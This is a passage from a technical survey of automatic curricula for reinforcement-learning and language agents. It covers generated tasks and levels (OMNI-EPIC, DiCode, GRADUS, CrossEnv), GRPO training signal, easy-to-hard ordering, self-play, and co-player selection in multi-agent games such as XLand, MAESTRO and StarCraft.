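Measuring learning progress can identify tasks that a student can learn, but many learnable tasks are pointless. Faldor, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the example of kicking a ball into a goal at slightly different positions. An earlier system, OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness), used a language model to judge which learnable tasks were also new and worthwhile. Formulas for interestingness had worked badly because optimising them produced tasks that scored well without being interesting. But OMNI could choose only from a narrow, predefined set of tasks.

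Faldor and colleagues' extension, OMNI-EPIC, lets the model write the tasks. Each round works as follows:

1. Pick a task from an archive at random, and retrieve the tasks most similar to it, including ones that agents failed to learn.
2. Ask a language model to describe a new task in words, given these examples.
3. Have it write Python code for the simulated world, the reward and a separate test of success. If the code doesn't compile, the model gets up to five chances to fix it.
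4. Ask a language model whether the task is interestingly different from its nearest neighbours in the archive, and discard it if not.
5. Train an agent on the task, starting from the policy that learned the most similar earlier one. If the agent fails, the model can revise the task.

In a run with a simulated R2D2 robot, the system generated 23 tasks. Agents learned 16 and failed 6, and the model rejected one as uninteresting. After an agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing. The run shows that the teacher could adapt, but not that it worked better than other teachers. Each task also had its own specialist agent, so the run gives little evidence about whether such tasks produce a more general one.

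### Dreaming in Code

More recent work trains a single agent on generated levels and compares it with agents trained in other ways. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* presents DiCode, a teacher for Craftax, a game in which the player gathers resources, makes tools, fights monsters and descends through dungeon floors. Achievements are worth from 1 point (collecting wood) to 8 points (defeating the hardest enemies), and the later ones depend on many earlier skills.

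The teacher is Qwen3-235B, a language model with downloadable weights. Each level it writes specifies a starting world and inventory, some game mechanics, such as how often monsters appear and how hard they hit, and a goal made up of Craftax's own achievements. After starting with four hand-written levels, DiCode repeats this cycle:

1. Choose a parent level that the student solves at least half the time, but whose existing offspring it all solves less than a quarter of the time. Among these parents, favour those with high learnability.
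2. Give the model the game's rules, a description of the parent, and the student's success rates on the parent and in the full game. Ask it to describe a new level with one main change.
3. Have the model turn the description into code.
4. Run the agent briefly in the level to catch code that crashes.
5. Train on a mixture of new levels, replayed levels and the full game, which always gets 20 percent of the simulation.

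About 60 percent of the programs pass the fourth step, which checks only that the code runs. A level with an unreachable goal can therefore enter training, but its learnability would be zero.

The student could also ignore a level's goal and collect easy points, since the game's ordinary rewards still apply. The teacher would then classify the level as hard even though the student had not pursued its goal. DiCode therefore adds a bonus for reaching the goal, equal to at least twice the student's recent average return in the full game.

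The goal of one early level was iron armour, and the level supplied the workstations and extra resources. Once the student did well on it, the model wrote a version with less help and a larger goal. The student's average success rate on its training levels stayed around 50 percent throughout.

After two billion steps, DiCode's students had a mean return of 48.55 on 1,024 unseen worlds. The best baseline, the same agent trained without a curriculum, had 41.59, so level replay, Sampling for Learnability and domain randomisation gave no advantage over ordinary training. DiCode's students made iron armour in 47 percent of episodes, against 15 percent for the best baseline. They defeated gnome warriors in 15 percent of episodes and gnome archers in 11 percent, which no baseline managed.

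This comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods. They could choose only among random seeds, which change the terrain but not the starting equipment or the rules, and most of Craftax's difficulty comes from its chain of skills. DiCode's advantage therefore combines a different teacher with a much richer set of levels. The ablations help separate the two:

| Version | Mean return |
|---|---|
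| Full DiCode | 48.55 |
| Parent level chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Smaller language model (80 billion parameters) | 45.88 |
| Smaller language model (30 billion parameters) | 44.38 |
| Model sets only the goal | 42.82 |
| Model sees neither the parent level nor the student's results | 41.12 |
| No curriculum | 41.59 |

Most of the benefit disappears if the model can't change the starting conditions and mechanics, or if it writes levels without knowing how the student is doing. The version without information about the student also lacks the parent level, so either omission could be responsible. Choosing parent levels at random lowers performance by only about two points on average, but success against both kinds of gnome falls below 1 percent.

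DiCode is also slow. A run took about 32 hours, including 14 spent recompiling the simulator for new levels, compared with 9 hours for the agent without a curriculum. Both agents trained for the same number of steps, so the comparison doesn't show how the agent without a curriculum would have done with three times as many.

### When a group of attempts gives no signal

Language models that act as agents often train in two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, often from a stronger model. The second is reinforcement learning. A common algorithm for it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task with each other. Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossEnv*, use groups of eight and compute the advantage of attempt i as

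Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / (σ + 10⁻⁶)

where Rᵢ is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. An algorithm with a value estimate could still learn from eight unexpected successes, but GRPO has no expectation apart from the group's own average. With a success rate of p and n independent attempts, the chance of a mixed group is

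1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate | Mixed outcomes, 8 attempts | Mixed outcomes, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% |
| 20% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 95% | 34% | 56% |

With two attempts, the formula reduces to 2p(1 − p), twice the learnability score. Larger groups flatten the curve, so tasks with success rates from 20 to 80 percent are almost equally likely to produce a signal. A rare success also has a strong effect, since a single success among eight attempts gets an advantage of about 2.6, compared with 1 for each success in an evenly split group.

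Partial credit can provide a training signal even when every attempt in a group fails. Yu and colleagues reward progress on a task's checks and subtract 0.01 for each invalid action, so failed attempts usually get slightly different rewards. But dividing by σ removes the scale of those differences. If eight attempts are identical except for one invalid action in one of them, that attempt gets an advantage of about −2.6, equal in magnitude to the advantage of the only success in a group of eight.

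### Building harder tasks from an environment's rules

Most language-agent curricula try to supply tasks of suitable difficulty by constructing them that way. Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026) published one such method, GRADUS, in October 2026. It starts with an existing environment, such as an airline's booking system and its written policies. A language model lists the possible outcomes of each action and the conditions for each outcome. It then combines these outcomes into longer tasks, as in this airline example:

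| Depth | What the customer wants | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | To cancel an old, uninsured economy booking after a change of plans | Refuse |
| 1 | A way around the refusal | Upgrade the booking to business class, which makes it cancellable, then cancel it |
| 2 | Also, more baggage on another booking | Keep the two bookings apart |
| 3 | Also, a replacement flight | Find that there are no suitable seats |
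| 4 | To cancel every booking except one | Apply the policy to each booking separately |

A final rewrite makes the request harder to interpret without changing the required actions, for example by having the customer accept the upgrade only below a certain price. Across the generated tasks, an untrained student's success rate fell steadily with depth, from 87 to 17 percent. The method also keeps a record of the policy outcomes its tasks already cover and prompts the model for the missing ones.

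Each task comes with a reference solution. An agent that can't see the reference attempts the task, and GRADUS replays both solutions in the environment. It accepts the task if both solutions reach the same outcome and the policy checks pass. If not, a language model works out whether the task or the attempted solution is at fault and sends it back for repair.

Many other systems discard tasks that fail such a check, which biases the training set towards easy ones. Medium-hard and hard tasks made up 41 percent of the tasks GRADUS accepted in the first round, 75 percent of those it recovered in the second, and 83 percent of those it recovered in the third.

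The main results are for a student with 30 billion parameters on two benchmarks, τ²-Bench (customer service) and CAR-Bench (an in-car assistant):

| Training | τ²-Bench | CAR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None on these tasks | 59% | 47% |
| Supervised, with Qwen3-235B generating the tasks and solutions | 76% | 62% |
| Supervised, with Claude Opus 4.5 generating them | 84% | 76% |
| The same, followed by reinforcement learning | 89% | 83% |

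Supervised training on generated solutions accounts for 25 of the 30 points gained on τ²-Bench and 29 of the 36 on CAR-Bench. Reinforcement learning has less room to improve the score because it comes last, but these are still mainly results about imitation. GRADUS puts shallow tasks mostly in the supervised stage and deep ones mostly in the reinforcement stage. Ping and colleagues didn't test the reverse order, so the results don't show whether this one helps.

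All the ablations use supervised training alone, with Qwen3-235B generating the data. On ambiguous requests to the in-car assistant, the full method scored 60 percent. The score fell to 45 percent without the list of conditional outcomes, 46 without the final rewrites, 52 without the coverage ledger and 55 without the step-by-step deepening. Scores varied by 3 to 5 points between runs, so the 5-point drop without deepening may be noise.

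To measure the effect of task validity, Ping and colleagues added the checks one at a time and measured success on telecom tasks. The student scored 38 percent before training and 65 percent after training on unchecked data. Its score rose to 68 percent when they sampled several solutions and kept one that matched the reference, to 71 percent when they added retries with feedback, and to 75 percent when they also repaired faulty tasks. Most of the gain therefore came from training on unchecked data.

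### From one service to several

CrossEnv, from November 2026, varies difficulty by changing the number of services a task involves. A travel task might require the agent to book a flight and a hotel, then reserve a restaurant that suits the arrival time and the hotel's location. The generator links services through the types of objects they share, such as people, cities and hotels. It then makes their records consistent, so that a hotel has the same address in the booking system and on the map.

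| Level | Tasks | Training | Average length of reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One service | Supervised, 800 solutions | 4.7 turns |
| 2 | Two services in one business domain | Reinforcement, 579 tasks | 4.8 turns |
| 3 | Three or more services in one domain | Reinforcement, 620 tasks | 8.7 turns |
| 4 | Three or more services across domains | Reinforcement, 600 tasks | 12.7 turns |
| 5 | As level 4, plus questions to the user | Reinforcement, 355 tasks | 13.8 turns |

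To test whether tasks with several services help, Yu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter student with reinforcement learning on either single-service or multi-service tasks, starting from the same supervised checkpoint. Multi-service training scored higher on all three reported benchmarks. It scored 20.0 percent against 15.4 on Claw-Eval, a set of general assistant tasks, and 7.5 against 6.7 on a shopping benchmark. On τ²-Bench, the supervised stage had lowered the student's score to 8.5. Multi-service training raised it to 11.5, which only matched the original model, and single-service training raised it to 8.8.

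Another experiment compared training on levels 2 to 4 in order with training on all three mixed together. After about 240 GPU-hours each, the ordered version had a higher success rate at every level. But the runs differed in batch size, parallelism and the settings of the reference model that limits how far the policy drifts. The ordered version also included more attempts, perhaps because its early tasks were short. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. The result is reasonable evidence that their whole training schedule helps, but only weakly supports starting with easy tasks.

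### Invalid tasks and wrong checkers

Generated tasks need a program to check whether the agent succeeded, and any errors in that program become part of the training signal. DiCode largely avoids this problem because Craftax already detects achievements. OMNI-EPIC uses a language model to write its success tests, so its count of 16 learned tasks depends on those tests being correct.

An example from Ping and colleagues shows how a bad check can reward the wrong behaviour. The reference solution for one airline task was to refuse to cancel a booking because part of the trip had supposedly been flown. In the database, however, the airline had cancelled that flight, which made the booking cancellable. In one attempt, the agent guessed from the date that the flight had departed and refused to cancel. In the next, it looked up the flight's status and correctly cancelled the booking, contradicting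 the reference. GRADUS used this conflict to repair the task. If the original task had been used for reinforcement learning, its check would have favoured the careless attempt on this point.

Under GRPO, a checker that rejects every attempt is less harmful than one that passes some attempts for the wrong reason. If rewards are all-or-nothing, rejecting every attempt gives the whole group the same reward, so the task only wastes computation. When some attempts pass for the wrong reason, rewards within the group differ, which produces a strong but misleading training signal.

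Automatic checks miss some errors. Two people reviewed 137 difficult exam tasks that had passed GRADUS's checks. On average, they judged the reference outcome correct in 87.5 percent of airline tasks, 90.5 percent of in-car tasks and all the retail tasks. These tasks were chosen because Claude Opus 4.5 matched the reference in at most five of eight attempts. A wrong reference makes a task look hard, so this selection probably raised the error rate, and the ordinary training tasks may contain fewer errors. Any teacher that seeks out difficult tasks also risks selecting ones with wrong references.

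CrossEnv keeps a task only if the reference solution passes its checks and at least two of five independent attempts succeed. This screens out many impossible tasks, but also many hard ones. A valid task that the testing agent solves half the time passes this filter about 81 percent of the time, while one it solves 10 percent of the time passes only about 8 percent of the time. The filter can also miss bad checks. The expected outcomes come partly from running the reference solution, so a task can pass if the reference contains a mistake that other agents also tend to make.

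### Does easy-to-hard order help?

The cleanest comparison of task order found no benefit from ordering the tasks. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained six models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on generated arithmetic and logic problems, then tested them on harder problems than any in training. They defined difficulty by problem structure, such as the number of reasoning steps. The orderings included easy to hard, hard to easy, mixed ranges and random sampling, and each received the same number of training updates.

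No ordering consistently beat random sampling, in either supervised or reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, a model with 1 billion parameters solved 3 percent of chained arithmetic problems with 11 or more steps. After training on problems with one to five steps, it solved 27 percent when the training problems came in random order and 28 percent when they went from easy to hard. A larger model reached 87 percent with either ordering.

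On another set of arithmetic problems, the smallest Llama model initially solved only 4 to 10 percent of the harder training problems. By the calculation about mixed groups, many groups would therefore have given no signal at first, yet this model also did about equally well in both orders. The likely reason is that a random mixture always includes easy problems, and what the model learns from them soon makes the harder ones solvable.

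The experiment used fixed difficulty labels, so it didn't test a teacher that adapts to the student's current success rate. Mordig and colleagues note that training order might affect how fast a model learns rather than its final accuracy, and that results might differ for larger models or messier problems.

Some results for other kinds of training are positive. *mR3* (2025) compared six orderings of the training data for a model that judges other models' answers, and easy to hard did best on a validation set. Results from pretraining, where a model learns to predict large amounts of text, are mixed. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) shuffled the data that three curricula had used up to their best checkpoints. Models trained on the shuffled data beat the full random baseline but did worse than those trained on the ordered data, which suggests that selection and order both helped. *Curriculum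 Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that order had few effects on grammar tests, some of them negative. One ordering raised scores on one type of question by about 9 percentage points, while another lowered scores on certain quantifiers by about 14.

*ZGCM-1* (2026) reports that code prediction improved from 1.99 to 0.81 bits per byte, while results on general benchmarks got slightly worse. But its curriculum ordered only the natural-language documents by difficulty, after removing outliers that were mostly corrupted text. The code was in random order, so the gain is hard to attribute to learning code from easy to hard.

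### Models that set their own problems

A model can also act as both teacher and student. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single language model proposes tasks and solves them. The tasks involve reasoning about code, so an environment can check the answers by running the code. Training rewards the model for correct solutions and for proposing tasks that are challenging but learnable. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a related system, R-Zero, in which a challenger and a solver start from the same base model and the challenger learns to pose problems at the limit of the solver's ability.

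These systems need no human-written tasks, but their progress often doesn't last. *R-Diverse* (2026) notes that self-play training can collapse after early gains, and attributes this partly to problems that only seem varied. A generator that avoids repetition only within the current batch can return to the same problems a few rounds later. It can also produce problems with different wording and numbers that require the same reasoning. A filter that compares texts would miss this second kind of repetition.

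The timing of generation may matter too. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) compared problems proposed one at a time during training with 6,400 problems written beforehand in batches of 16. The prompt for the problems written beforehand asked for a wide range of difficulty, but they were still less varied, and the model learned arithmetic less well from them. The timing, the batch size, or the proposer's learning during training, which happened only in the first version, could explain the result.

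*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* cites a study that traces collapse to two weaknesses: poor control over which problems enter training, and rewards with too little connection to reality. The second is a particular risk when training uses agreement among the model's own answers in place of a checker. An ambiguous problem can look ideally difficult because the model's answers split evenly, and a mistake the model makes consistently can look like a correct answer. Checking answers by running code avoids much of this risk, but it limits the curriculum to problems that a program can check.

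Researchers have tried several ways to keep the problems varied. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes SPICE, which bases each question on a passage from a document collection, and quality-diversity methods, which keep an archive of many different kinds of solutions. GRADUS's coverage ledger applies a similar idea to policy outcomes. In the airline and retail environments, GRADUS covered 1.4 to 2.9 times as many distinct combinations of policy and outcome as the methods it was compared with. Those methods' coverage levelled off as they generated more examples.

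## Other agents as part of the curriculum

In a game with several players, the other players are part of the task, so training can get harder without new levels. A teacher can therefore control difficulty by choosing an agent's co-players, which may be partners or opponents, as well as by choosing levels. The most useful co-player often depends on the level.

### How a co-player changes the task

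For the first version of XLand, Stooke and colleagues defined a task as a world, a goal for each player and a policy for each co-player. In one example, two players both earn reward for holding either a purple sphere or a yellow one. If the co-player runs off with the purple sphere, the agent should probably go for the yellow one. If the co-player instead hunts the agent with a tagging gadget, which removes a player for three seconds and then returns it to its starting position, the agent may do better to hide or to tag first. The best behaviour differs even though the world and the goals are the same. The agent also can't see the co-player's goal, so it has to judge the situation from the co-player's behaviour.

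A level can likewise be easy against one opponent and hard against another. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) points out that an arena without cover may be hardest against an opponent that attacks head-on, while winding corridors may be harder against a defensive one.

If co-players are still learning, a level the student has mastered can become hard again because an opponent has improved. The teacher's stored score for that level may then be out of date, even if the student hasn't changed.

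### Self-play and its cycles

The simplest source of co-players is self-play, in which the agent plays against copies of itself. In a symmetric game without draws, an agent beats an exact copy half the time, which is the success rate with the highest learnability. The copy improves whenever the agent does, so the opponent never becomes too easy, and nobody has to estimate its difficulty.

But an agent can keep beating its latest opponent without getting any better overall. XLand includes a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player can hold a yellow, purple or black sphere. Purple beats yellow, black beats purple, and yellow beats black. Suppose the agent starts by always holding yellow, and each new version learns the best reply to the version before it:

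| Version | Sphere it holds | Against the previous version | Against the version before that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yellow | – | – |
| 2 | Purple | Wins | – |
| 3 | Black | Wins | Loses |
| 4 | Yellow | Wins | Loses |

Each version beats the one before it, which looks like steady progress, but version 4 is identical to version 1. Real agents can cycle in the same way when they forget how to play against their own earlier strategies.

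Fictitious self-play addresses the problem by training the agent against all its past versions, chosen with equal probability. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. After versions 1 and 2, the past versions are split equally between yellow and purple. Against this mixture, yellow scores −0.5 on average, black 0 and purple 0.5, so version 3 should stay with purple instead of switching to black. Black becomes the best choice only when more than two thirds of the past versions hold purple. Switches become rarer as the history grows, and each colour's share of it approaches one third. No strategy can beat that mixture on average, although the latest version may still hold just one colour.

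The drawback is that many past versions are weak. With 20 stored versions, only one game in 20 is against the newest. If the agent already beats 15 of them almost every time, three quarters of its games teach it very little.

Prioritised fictitious self-play, which DeepMind used to train its StarCraft agent AlphaStar, matches the agent more often with opponents it has trouble beating. One version chooses an opponent with probability proportional to (1 − w)^k, where w is the agent's win rate against that opponent and a larger k gives more weight to hard opponents. With k = 2 and three opponents that the agent beats 90, 50 and 20 percent of the time, it plays them in about 1, 28 and 71 percent of games.

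Win rates are an imperfect measure of what an opponent can teach. An opponent that the agent beats in every early game would have zero probability of being chosen again, so Samvelyan and colleagues added a small constant to each probability. A low win rate can also reflect the level rather than the opponent. In their laser-tag game, the random generator sometimes walls the players off from each other. Neither can win on such a level, so the agent has a win rate of zero but also zero regret.

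### Hide-and-seek and the first XLand

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) is a well-known early demonstration that opponents can act as a curriculum. Two teams of agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a world with movable objects. Their strategies developed in six phases, each of which put new pressure on the other team. For instance, after the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. The agents' objective was only to play hide-and-seek, and no designer specified that they should learn to use ramps next.

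Baker and colleagues also compared competition with intrinsic motivation, in which agents earn rewards for exploring. They report that competition led to skills much more relevant to people and may scale better as environments become more complex. According to Samvelyan and colleagues, random changes to the environment were also critical for the complex behaviour in hide-and-seek.

Two years later, Stooke and colleagues trained populations of agents in XLand over five generations. The pool of co-players began with one policy that did nothing and one that acted at random. At the end of each generation, the best agent joined the pool. The next generation's agents began by imitating it, and the researchers measured their progress partly against it.

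The task filter described earlier then chose among combinations of world, game and co-player. From the third generation on, the average strength of the co-players in the accepted tasks increased, and the games became more competitive. Nobody had set the filter to select strong opponents, but as the agents improved, games against weak opponents presumably became too easy for the filter to accept.

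The fifth generation outperformed the fourth even when the researchers kept training the fourth for just as long. This supports training in generations, but it doesn't necessarily show that the larger pool of opponents helped, because the fifth generation also had a better teacher.

The researchers saved 13 versions of the fifth-generation agent during training and matched every version against every other at hide-and-seek, with 1,000 worlds per pairing. Later versions were better at both hiding and seeking, with no sign of the forgetting that can produce cycles. These versions had never trained against each other, only against agents from previous generations, and hide-and-seek was not among the training games. They probably learned the skills from training games in which they had to see another player who was pursuing a different goal. This suggests that a modest number of co-players can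 provide varied experience if their goals vary.

Two further tests measured social behaviour. In a version of the game of Chicken, where each player can either cooperate or try to dominate, later versions of the agent cooperated more with copies of themselves but tended to dominate much earlier versions. In the other game, the agent could choose between two equally distant spheres, one of which the other player wanted. Later versions increasingly left that sphere alone, although this did not raise their average return.

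The agents were less impressive at rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent that always tried to hold the yellow sphere, the fourth-generation agent picked a sphere roughly at random. The fifth-generation agent stole the yellow sphere and kept it, which earned reward, but neither agent deliberately picked purple, the obvious counter.

### Choosing the level and the opponent together

MAESTRO scores each pair of a level and a co-player by the student's regret against that co-player on that level, whereas XLand filtered tasks with thresholds.

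An invented example shows why a teacher should choose the two together:

| Regret | Open arena | Maze | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Ambusher | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.30 | |

A teacher that separately picks the level and the co-player with the highest average regret chooses the open arena and the ambusher. That pairing has a regret of only 0.3, half that of the attacker in the open arena. The ambusher's average is high because of the maze, where it can lie in wait, but the open arena has no cover.

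The method works as follows:

1. Keep a pool of frozen past versions of the student. Give each one its own buffer of levels.
2. Find the co-player whose buffer contains the level with the highest estimated regret, and choose that co-player most of the time. Give every other co-player a small minimum chance.
3. Apply robust replay to the chosen co-player's buffer, with that co-player as the opponent. As before, the student trains only on stored levels.
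4. From time to time, add a frozen copy of the current student to the pool, with an empty buffer.

Freezing the co-players and keeping separate buffers makes the scores more reliable. With a frozen opponent, only the student's own learning can make a stored score out of date. In ordinary self-play, the opponent is the current student, so it also changes after the score is stored.

In step 2, each co-player has at least a λ/N chance of being chosen, where N is the pool size. With ten co-players and λ = 0.1, the setting in the experiments, the highest-scoring one gets a 91 percent chance and the other nine get 1 percent each. The choice depends on the single highest score in each buffer, so one badly overestimated level could attract most of the training. This is a concern because the method uses maximum Monte Carlo and positive value loss, the regret approximations that mostly selected already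 mastered levels in the JaxNav robot simulator.

#### What the theory guarantees

Samvelyan and colleagues prove that if training reaches equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the student plays optimally in a version of the game where only the opponent knows the level in advance. The levels in this version come from a distribution that maximises the student's regret. If both players can also see everything, the student's policy is part of a Nash equilibrium on every level the teacher uses.

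As with earlier regret methods, training isn't guaranteed to converge, and the researchers leave open the question of when it does. Their two test games also restrict what the players can see, so the stronger result doesn't apply. The car-racing game isn't strictly zero-sum either, because the second car to reach a piece of track still earns half the reward the first car gets.

#### Results in laser tag and car racing

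In the laser-tag game, each player sees only the 5 by 5 area of the grid in front of it. A player who tags the opponent gains 1 point, the opponent loses 1 point, and the round ends. The researchers trained agents on random grids and tested them on 13 levels designed by people. They trained the racing agents on random tracks and tested them on copies of Formula One circuits.

The researchers compared MAESTRO with six alternatives, each of which chose levels by domain randomisation or robust replay, and opponents by self-play, fictitious self-play or prioritised fictitious self-play. They then held a round-robin tournament between the trained agents, so every agent met opponents it had never trained with. MAESTRO had the highest return in both games. In laser tag, the self-play methods led early on because they updated the student more often, but MAESTRO soon overtook them.

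To test how much the choice of opponent mattered, the researchers kept the rest of MAESTRO but chose co-players either at random or by win rate. Both versions learned more slowly and ended up less robust than the original, so MAESTRO's advantage came not only from its use of past versions of the agent and separate buffers, but also from using regret to choose opponents.

MAESTRO's agents also beat specialists on average across four laser-tag levels and three racing circuits. Each specialist had trained on only one of these, for the same number of updates as MAESTRO's agents, which had never seen any of them. The specialists' familiarity with the level or circuit evidently didn't make up for their narrower training. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest that varied training can help agents explore and reduce overfitting to particular co-players.

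The levels that MAESTRO selected also changed with the opponents. In laser tag, the grids became larger at first, which made them harder to navigate. When more skilful opponents joined the pool, large grids produced less regret, and the teacher moved to smaller grids with many walls. Players meet sooner and more often on these grids, so the student practises fighting as well as navigation. Replay methods that scored only the level also came to favour dense walls, but did not shrink the grids as much.

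### Two-player tasks in XLand 2.0

A stronger opponent usually makes a competitive game harder, whereas a capable partner can make a cooperative game easier, but only if the two players' actions fit together. For example, if a task needs two objects from opposite ends of a world, two players can save time by each fetching a different one. Either player can fetch either object, so the difficulty is settling on who fetches which.

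*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes a separate agent trained on an even mixture of single-player tasks and fully cooperative two-player tasks. To make a two-player task, the generator randomly replaces some references to the first player in a single-player task with references to the second. It gives both players the same goal but draws the hidden parts of the rules separately for each, so one player may know a rule that the other has to discover.

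In a hand-written example, both players score when the first player holds a yellow sphere. The sphere doesn't exist at the start, and the players have to make it by triggering three rules in the right order. Two other rules destroy important ingredients, so a careless partner can ruin the trial for both.

The co-players came from fictitious self-play. The pool started with a policy that acted at random and gained a copy of the learning agent every 500 million frames. Level replay then selected combinations of world, game and co-player for further training.

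The agent improved with more trials on almost 90 percent of the held-out test tasks. With few trials, two copies of it explored possible solutions, sometimes separately and sometimes together. With more trials, they coordinated their movements and divided up the work, with the shared reward as their only incentive.

To measure the benefit of a competent partner, the team compared two copies of the agent playing together with one copy playing alongside a partner that acted at random. The two copies scored much higher, both with a single trial and with several. The comparison used only the 216 of the 1,000 test tasks that one player could solve alone and whose goals and rules didn't refer to players. It therefore shows that a second competent player helps on tasks that don't require one, but it doesn't cover tasks where cooperation is essential.

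The team ran each task with the random partner twice, with the agent once as the first player and once as the second, and kept the higher score. This should, if anything, make the gap smaller. But a random partner can move a useful object or trigger a dead end, so some of the gap may reflect this interference. A partner that stood still would have been a better substitute for playing alone.

### When two agents learn separately

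In self-play, an agent trains with a current or earlier copy of its own network. In *Emergence of Collective Open-Ended Exploration from Decentralized Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Bornemann, Nisioti and colleagues (2023) instead trained two separate networks at the same time, with no training information shared between them.

The agents lived in a two-dimensional world of connected rooms, where each task had three stages. A stage might require them to activate landmarks, combine two objects, or carry the right object to a machine that turns it into another one. Solving a stage could create objects needed later. The agents had 1,000 steps to finish and weren't told what the stages were or what order they came in. A single agent could solve every training task, but two could work faster.

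Both agents received the same reward when either of them completed a stage. In one version of training, they always worked together. In the other, they worked together in half of the episodes, and in the rest each agent worked alone on its own task in its own copy of the world.

The agents that always trained together did worse on joint tasks than the pair that trained alone in half their episodes. They failed the third stage in most episodes, usually because they ran out of time. When tested separately, one was much better than the other. Training alone in half the episodes narrowed this gap and made both agents better on their own. Together, they solved more than 70 percent of the three-stage training tasks.

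Bornemann and colleagues attribute the difference to credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to a reward. If one agent carries the right object to the machine while the other walks in circles, both get the reward, so training makes walking in circles more likely too. As the better agent then solves more of the stages, the weaker one gets more reward for things it didn't do. In a solo episode, an agent's reward can come only from its own actions.

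The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because agents in solo episodes also have to practise every part of a task, including parts they might leave to a partner. An experiment could separate the two effects by keeping all episodes joint and rewarding only the agent that completed the stage.

The pair trained on both kinds of episode performed no worse when the shapes and colours were new. The agents also did well on stages that required both of them, such as activating two landmarks within ten steps of each other, although nothing in training had required cooperation. They did slightly better than agents trained only on tasks of this kind, perhaps because those tasks were too hard to learn from at first.

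On a harder test, one agent had to keep a pressure plate active while the other took an object to a machine. They succeeded in 45 percent of attempts. Both agents often got stuck returning to the plate whenever it switched off, until one of them left to explore. The researchers suggest this came from a habit of splitting up to search, which had saved time in training.

The agents also transferred to tasks with six stages, twice as many as in training. These tasks contained more objects, and so many more combinations to try. However, the time limit rose from 1,000 to 4,000 steps, which doubled the average time per stage. The researchers also set the agents' usual reward input to zero, because this improved performance on the later stages. This is good evidence that the agents could keep exploring for longer than in training, but they were not under the same time pressure.

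### Cooperating with a stranger

Agents that work well together may still fail with other partners. For example, suppose the two agents in a pair have to meet at one of two landmarks. If one pair learns always to go left and another always to go right, each pair succeeds every time, but agents that swap partners never meet. Self-play can easily produce such conventions, because the agent's partner is a copy of itself and always shares them.

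Varied partners could prevent this, because an agent that trains with some partners who go left and others who go right has to watch what its partner does. Varied levels might have the same effect. If the number and position of the landmarks keep changing, "always go left" stops being a useful rule, and the agent may learn to follow its partner even if it has only trained with one.

The cooperative experiments above can't show whether varied tasks or varied partners help more. The XLand 2.0 agent trained with both, but the main comparison paired it with either an exact copy of itself or a random policy, not with a competent, unfamiliar partner. Bornemann and colleagues varied the tasks widely, but each agent trained and was tested with the same single partner. Swapping partners between two separately trained pairs would have shown whether the agents had learned to cooperate in general or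 only with each other.

Fictitious self-play may also provide little variety even with many partners. If an agent adopts a convention early, most of its past versions will share it, and adding 50 more of these versions won't expose the agent to a different one. Partners from separate training runs are more likely to have settled on different conventions.

The evidence about unfamiliar co-players is better in games that are at least partly competitive. Stooke and colleagues tested their final agent with seven co-players, most of them trained agents it had never met, and it earned some reward in every test task that a person could solve. MAESTRO's tournament also used unfamiliar opponents. But competing against unfamiliar opponents takes different skills from cooperating with unfamiliar partners. An agent can prepare for opponents by learning a strategy that is hard to exploit, whereas two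 cautious partners may still go to different landmarks.

### Using video to choose tasks for a team

MAESTRO is designed for two players, and its scores depend on returns and value estimates. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (July 2026) instead tries using a video of the whole team in action.

The method, Visual Inspection of Policies, trains teams of units in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. The learning agents control one army, and the game's built-in AI controls the other. A task specifies the units on each side and the difficulty setting of the built-in AI, so choosing a task also means choosing the opponents. The method repeats four steps:

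1. Train the team on the current task for 10 million steps.
2. Record one episode.
3. Give a video language model the recording, the team's win rate and a list of the tasks used so far, and ask it for the next task.
4. Match its answer to the most similar name on the list of available tasks, in case it has proposed one that doesn't exist.

The argument for video is that it can distinguish between failures that have the same score. In one example, the team gained a clear advantage in numbers but then lost to a single remaining enemy. Its win rate was zero, the same as that of a team with no chance of winning, so learnability would also have given the task a score of zero. The model kept the team on the same task, and the team's win rate rose to about 80 percent.

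The researchers trained on 12 maps and kept three others for testing. Because policies rarely transfer directly between StarCraft maps, they trained each team for another 10 million steps on the test map before measuring its win rate. The figures are means over five runs.

| Curriculum before the test map | 10 marines against 11 | 3 Stalkers against 4 Zealots | 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side |
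|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 4% | 16% |
| Random tasks | 49% | 0% | 59% |
| Language model without video | 51% | 0% | 21% |
| Replay with positive value loss | 4% | 0% | 3% |
| Replay with maximum Monte Carlo | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model with video | 53% | 84% | 76% |

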